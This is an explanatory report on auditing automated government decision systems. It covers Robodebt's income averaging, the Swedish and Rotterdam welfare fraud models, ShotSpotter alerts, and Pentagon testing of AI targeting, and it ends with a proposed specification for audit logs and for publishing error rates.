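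The royal commission that investigated the scheme concluded that this use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law, the legal magazine LSJ reports. An average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. A debt could therefore be legally invalid even if the person had been overpaid.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) separates legal error from factual error. It distinguishes people whose debts, once officials recalculated them with other evidence, were smaller than the sum the government had collected from people whose recalculated debts were equal or larger. The original averaged debts had no valid basis in either group. An evaluator should report both error rates. For debts that rested on averaging alone, the legal error rate is 100 percent, but finding the factual error rate requires recalculating each debt.

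Appeals are much better evidence of legal errors than of factual ones. If a tribunal finds that averaging can't prove a debt, the same reasoning applies to everyone whose debt was based on averaging, including those who never appealed, so it hardly matters that appellants are unrepresentative. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible under the next government, told parliament that the royal commission had found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). That is about one for every 1,000 people with a debt, but a single well-reasoned ruling should have been enough to trigger a legal review.

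The department did not appeal these rulings or change its policy. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that an appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the cases public. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and one person could have read the rulings on averaging.

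Officials had treated the method as reliable enough to prove wrongdoing. Passages of the commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia describe internal legal advice based on the assumption that anyone with a debt calculated by averaging must have failed to report income. Yet legal advice in 2014 had been that averaging would not be lawful.

The scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, the year a class action began. In 2020 it reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, by which time the earliest had stood for about five years. A court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered for it, far fewer than the scheme had pursued, so even an offer of money did not bring most of them forward.

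### How to re-review the flags

1. **Obtain the full list.** It should include withdrawn flags and those settled on appeal, with dates and the version of the system. An outside party should hold a copy, because totals can change. Michigan's first announcement covered 53,633 flagged cases, while the cases in its last one add up to 67,739.
2. **Fix the rule for "wrong" first.** The legal basis, the overpayment and the intent each need their own definition and their own result.
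3. **Review the cases blind.** Reviewers from outside the original unit should see the evidence without the system's finding or the penalty. In Michigan and Britain, the agency that had made the accusations also reviewed them.
4. **Contact people in more than one way.** A letter to an old address cannot distinguish someone who has emigrated from someone who has moved down the road.
5. **Report unresolved cases separately.** The evaluator should publish bounds for everyone flagged in the same period, and count people as well as cases.

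An agency can discover that something is badly wrong without waiting for a complete re-review. Michigan could have stopped the automatic fraud findings in 2014 based on a small random sample, then re-reviewed the remaining cases to learn whom to repay.

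## Auditing a system from outside the institution

An outside auditor has less reason to protect the institution than an agency does when it reviews its own fraud findings, but the auditor usually sees less of the evidence. The records an auditor can get mainly determine what the audit can establish.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public records only | The rules, the definitions and whether anybody has tested the system | Usually every error rate |
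| Aggregate statistics | Bounds on error rates, and whether official claims add up | Why flags were wrong |
| Case-level data with outcomes | Precision and, with a random sample, the false positive and miss rates | Which inputs caused the errors |
| The model itself | Whom it flags, and how each input changes the score | Whether the flags are right |
| Classified logs, under clearance | All of the above for a military system, if the logs include inputs and outcomes | Whether the logs are complete |

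An auditor may have one kind of access without the others. Journalists obtained a fraud-detection model from the Dutch city of Rotterdam but no outcomes, and in Sweden they obtained outcomes but no model.

### Public records and totals

Journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. When the journalists tested Sweden's Social Insurance Agency by requesting figures from its own annual reports, the agency refused to release even those, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*.

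Published figures still showed that the definition of fraud was weak. The Swedish agency estimates that it wrongly pays 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year to parents who stay home with sick children, and that 800 million of this is deliberate fraud. Caseworkers had checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent, but they did not examine intent. The agency counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, which classified nearly a quarter of the incorrect applications as fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share would be just over 6 percent. The agency would not explain why it chose two days, saying that this would help fraudsters.

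Court records offer little support for the two-day rule. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases. Of these, 249 (24 percent) ended in a conviction or plea bargain. Some of the other suspects may still have been dishonest, because a criminal conviction requires strong proof of intent.

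An auditor can learn little about a system's precision from totals that leave out outcomes. Lighthouse Reports found that Copenhagen investigates only 13 percent of the cases that Denmark's benefits agency flags. If every investigation confirmed a violation, precision would be at least 13 percent. Without the results, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

### Sweden: outcomes without the model

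In 2018 the inspectorate that supervises the Social Insurance Agency concluded that the agency's model for flagging parents' applications did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this finding and refused to give the journalists the case-level data behind it. The journalists eventually got the same data by requesting it from the inspectorate.

The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model picked 5,082 of them, and the agency drew the other 1,047 at random. For each person, the data show whether investigators found a mistake, but not whether it was deliberate.

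In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. The sample contained about 590 women and 460 men. If a fifth of each group had made mistakes, women's true rate could plausibly be up to 1.3 times men's, which is too small a difference to explain the gap. The model might have selected women because their mistakes involved more money or looked more deliberate, but there isn't enough data to tell.

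The table compares the first group in each row with the second. A ratio of 2 means twice as high.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of a wrong flag for people without mistakes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree and degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

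The last two columns can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 500,000 women and 500,000 men apply, and a fifth of each group makes a mistake. The model flags 3,000 women and 2,000 men, and half of the flags in each group are right. Precision is 50 percent for both groups, so an agency that looks only at precision will see no difference between them. But 1,500 of the 400,000 women without mistakes face a needless investigation, compared with 1,000 of the 400,000 men, so the risk for these women is 1.5 times as high.

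The flags were right more often for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish one, so part of the gap in selection may reflect a real difference in how often the two groups made mistakes. That difference can't explain the whole gap, because people with a foreign background made up a larger share of those flagged than of those with mistakes in the random sample.

To estimate the false positive and miss rates, the journalists scaled the random sample up to all 977,730 applicants. Men made up 43.94 percent of the sample, which implies about 429,600 male applicants. The journalists multiplied this number by the share of sampled men with mistakes to estimate how many men had made one, then subtracted the men the model had correctly flagged to estimate how many it missed. This method assumes that investigators checked random and flagged cases equally thoroughly.

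The miss rate must have been very high. If about a fifth of all applicants made mistakes, roughly 196,000 people did, and 5,082 flags could have caught at most 2.6 percent of them. The miss rate is high because the agency investigated so few people, so it is not evidence that the model ranks people badly.

After the inspectorate's criticism, the agency designed its own fairness procedure:

1. It compares a group's share of the flagged people with its share of the random sample. The model fails if the share has doubled, halved or changed by more than 30 percentage points.
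2. If the model fails, the agency compares the group's share of the flagged people with its share of the correctly flagged people. A gap of more than 10 points is a second failure.
3. After a second failure, the agency's legal department decides whether to use the model anyway.

When Lighthouse Reports applied this procedure to the 2017 data, the model passed. The limits are so wide that the model could select 78 women for every 22 men before men's share fell by half. The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not release any results.

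The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It replied that its models are more accurate than random selection, and that a wrong selection is not a disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. The first claim may well be true, and the agency could prove it by publishing the models' precision next to the share of mistakes in the random sample. The second claim leaves out the burden of the investigation itself. If selection did no harm, the agency would have little reason for a procedure to ensure fair selection.

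### Rotterdam: the model without outcomes

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021, the city scored them from 0 to 1 on their risk of fraud, using a model built with the consulting firm Accenture. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city.

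The city gave the journalists its code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. When they raised the prospect of going to court, it also handed over the model file. They could then score any profile they liked, which allows a simple test:

1. Enter a realistic profile and record its score.
2. Change one input, such as gender, and score the profile again.
3. Repeat this for many profiles and see how often the change would push someone into the group that the city investigates.

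The last step matters because a change in score has consequences only if it moves someone across the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.70 and a changed input adds 0.05, someone at 0.60 is still not flagged, but someone at 0.67 is investigated. A migrant may also have a higher score because of language skills, neighborhood and work history together, so auditors need to test realistic combinations of inputs as well as single ones.

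The journalists found that the model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. It also gave people higher scores for signs of vulnerability, such as a caseworker's comment about low self-esteem. An auditor without access to the model would have struggled to discover this, because outcome data alone don't show why a score is high.

Experts told the journalists that the model did little better than random selection, meaning that its precision was close to the base rate. If 20 percent of recipients had broken a rule, 1,000 random investigations would find about 200 of them, and a slightly better model might find 240. The journalists could not check this because they never learned which flagged people had committed fraud.

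Even basic facts can stay unclear without a record of who was flagged. Lighthouse Reports describes the city as referring the top tenth of its ranking for investigation, which would be 3,000 people, but also puts the average at 1,000. An auditor can't explain the difference from the model file.

Rotterdam's court of audit had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. City officials told WIRED, which published the findings with Lighthouse Reports, that staff had always assessed flagged people before deciding on their benefits. As in Sweden, this defense applies to the final decision but not to the investigation. One mother of two was repeatedly investigated although she had done nothing wrong.

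### Chicago: what counts as a correct gunshot alert

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to the sound of gunfire. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. The records gave no outcome for 8,346 alerts, so the true share could be as high as 26 percent.

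The vendor replied that an alert can be right even if officers find no evidence. It put the system's accuracy at 97 percent, based on customer feedback. The police said the system had detected hundreds of shootings that nobody would otherwise have reported.

The inspector general and the vendor can both be right. The inspector general measured how often an alert leads officers to evidence of a crime, which matters for deciding whether to send them, while the vendor's claim is about whether somebody fired a gun. A shooter can drive away and leave no evidence, so the 9.1 percent figure isn't the precision of the gunfire detector.

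The two measures are linked by the share of real shots after which officers find evidence. If false alerts never lead to such evidence, then

precision for gunfire = 9.1% / (share of real shots after which officers find evidence)

| Share of real shots after which officers find evidence | Precision for gunfire |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 9.4% | 97% |

The vendor's figure is therefore possible only if officers find evidence after fewer than one in ten real shots. The figure is also weak evidence, because customers can report only the errors they notice. If officers find nothing and can't tell whether there was a shot, they have no error to report, and the alert counts as correct. An auditor could estimate how often officers find evidence after real shots by checking shootings that cameras or several witnesses had confirmed, although those may leave more evidence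 than most. The auditor could also fire blanks in known places to test whether the microphones detect shots, and play recordings of fireworks to test for false alerts.

### Official auditors

Journalists often have to negotiate or sue for records that official auditors can demand by law. But official auditors have weaknesses of their own.

| Auditor | Access | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
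| Inspector general | Internal records, including classified ones | The institution can reject the recommendations | The Pentagon refused to write a compliance plan for its civilian-harm policy |
| Audit court or national audit office | Government records, by law | It can recommend changes but not order them | Rotterdam's court of audit, Britain's National Audit Office and GAO |
| Parliamentary committee | Public hearings and written answers | It often relies on the institution's own figures | Britain's Treasury Committee questioned HMRC, whose counts later changed |
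| Pentagon test office | Test plans and results, often before a weapon enters service | The defense secretary can cut its staff | The 2025 cuts |

Official and unofficial auditors can also help each other. The Swedish inspectorate had the authority to obtain data but could not make the agency accept its conclusion. About six years later, journalists used the same data to test the conclusion in more ways, and published the data and their analysis so anyone can check their work.

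### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The office approves test plans, judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems.

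DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, has no chapter on Maven and gives no error rates for AI targeting. Its remarks on AI are general. For example, the office writes that it needs people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to "quantify performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". Maven may still have been tested, since the results may be classified.

Maven appears to meet the Pentagon testing office's criteria for oversight, which include high interest from Congress and a critical role in combat. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* explains that the law requires oversight only for programs that exceed a certain cost or that the secretary designates as major, but that the office may add others.

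*Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report on tools for choosing weapons and estimating damage, describes a database that an auditor could use. It is meant to collect all information about strikes, including video, mission reports and eventually chat logs. In 2025 its developers adapted it to CENTCOM's needs. Each strike is due to get an identification number that a separate targeting tool can follow through the damage assessment. If staff also entered the number of the AI output behind each target, an auditor could compare the AI's flags with the results of the strikes. The database's current purpose is to improve predictions of what a weapon will do to a target, which doesn't require knowing whether the target was the right one.

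The office has far fewer people for such work than it used to. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions the law did not require. At the time it had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). In a letter published in August 2026, members of the armed services committees said its authorized civilian posts had been cut from 126 to 30 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

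The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173 within a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programs had finished testing and others had ended or merged. Even so, there are now almost six programs for each authorized civilian post, up from about two.

Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) accepts that the changes streamlined some processes but concludes that they reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs to oversee, including some outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and had less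 secure space for classified work.

CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, presented official guidance that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI systems. Evaluators therefore have to keep checking these systems after they enter service, which takes more staff time than a single test before use.

By July 31, 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website. The lawmakers asked for the reports to be restored and cited a law that requires an unclassified version of any restricted report. As they quote it, however, the law requires the office to give that version to Congress and does not mention a website.

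### Laws that leave out defense and security

The main laws on AI transparency mostly exempt the systems whose errors are hardest to see from outside. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It covers police and border systems, but their entries go in a non-public section of the EU's register of high-risk systems. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defense and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

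In the United States, the testing and monitoring rules for high-impact AI do not cover national security systems. The Pentagon is also exempt from the yearly public inventory where the Department of Homeland Security lists its border-control tools. Freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold properly classified records.

These exemptions depend on how software is used, so the EU's law could cover an image-recognition program when a police force uses it but not when an army does.

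The Pentagon must still report yearly on civilian harm, and the test office must report on its evaluations, but neither report has to include an error rate for a targeting system's flags. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects in a fast-track acquisition program. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these projects and of classified programs.

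Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. It also calls for common practices on auditing, reporting and review after an attack. Governments could adopt the auditing practices without a moratorium.

### A minimum specification

An institution can make a later audit possible by meeting five requirements from the day it starts using a system.

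| Requirement | What it includes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log of flags | Every case processed, with the date, system version, score, threshold, human decision and resulting action; unflagged and rejected cases too | Awkward cases disappear, or nobody can say whether AI played a role |
| Retained inputs | The data as the system received them, with their source and the date of the last check | Nobody can tell an old record from a wrong inference |
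| Random audit quota | A fixed number of flagged and unflagged cases, which the auditor draws | The institution checks only the cases it chooses |
| Independent labels | A reference check by people who neither use the system nor answer to its users, under a written definition | The users decide whether they were wrong |
| Right to publish rates | Error rates with their margins, unresolved cases and definitions, by a fixed date | The institution releases only favorable figures |

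The quota should be a fixed number of cases rather than a percentage. Auditing 1 percent of 6,500 fraud flags, for example, means only 65 checks. If precision is 25 percent, the margin of error would be more than 10 percentage points.

The institution can send the auditor a cryptographic hash of the log every day. This is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The auditor can later use the hash to check that the log hasn't been altered, but can't learn anything about the cases from it. The hash won't help the auditor detect flags that staff never entered, so the system should write the log automatically.

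Storage is rarely a serious obstacle for welfare systems. Rotterdam's 315 inputs for 30,000 people come to about 9.5 million values, which fit on a laptop. Military video takes far more space, but an army can keep the frames the system used and a reference to the full recording.

Keeping personal data is risky, especially when most of the people in it are innocent. The institution should store the audit copy separately, bar investigators from searching it, and delete it on a set date after the deadlines for appeals and investigations. Australia's earliest Robodebt debts stood for about five years, so deleting the data after one year would have destroyed much of the evidence.

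### Secrecy

The Swedish agency argued that disclosure would help people cheat, which is plausible for some details. A claimant who learned that emails to the city raised the score could send fewer of them. But nobody can avoid a flag by changing their age or country of birth, and the agency didn't explain how publishing results by such traits would help anyone evade its checks. An overall rate, such as 98 correct flags out of 400 audited, reveals even less because it doesn't tell a fraudster what the system looks for.

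Publishing more detailed error rates carries more risk. If claimants read that a system misses 95 percent of undeclared partners, they would learn that this lie is rarely caught. If an army reported one wrong strike in a certain province in a certain week, local people could probably identify it. Auditors can reduce these risks by combining regions and periods, leaving out small groups and waiting a few months to publish. The delay needs a fixed end, or the institution can extend it whenever the results are embarrassing.

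Governments already publish rates while keeping cases and methods secret. The US tax authority keeps its selection formulas confidential but has long published estimates based on its random audits. In 2024, the Pentagon released figures showing that Maven identified objects much less accurately in bad weather. Those figures would help an enemy more than an overall error rate would. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported that it had enough data to judge the combat effectiveness of 11 weapon systems in fiscal year 2025, and found four of them effective.

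Vendors may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. But an auditor who needs only error rates can test the model without seeing the code, by submitting cases on the institution's own computers. The institution should secure the right to such tests in the purchase contract, since it will have less leverage once it depends on the product.

Where cases are secret, auditors with security clearances can examine them and publish only the totals. Inspectors general and GAO already do classified work. But the institution still controls the result if it can withdraw an auditor's clearance or classify the totals. Before the auditor draws a sample, the institution and the auditor should agree on the exact table to publish. Security officials should then be allowed to remove details that identify a source or a case, but not to change or withhold the overall rates. If they block publication anyway,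 the auditor should give the full table to the responsible legislative committee and state publicly that the institution blocked its publication.
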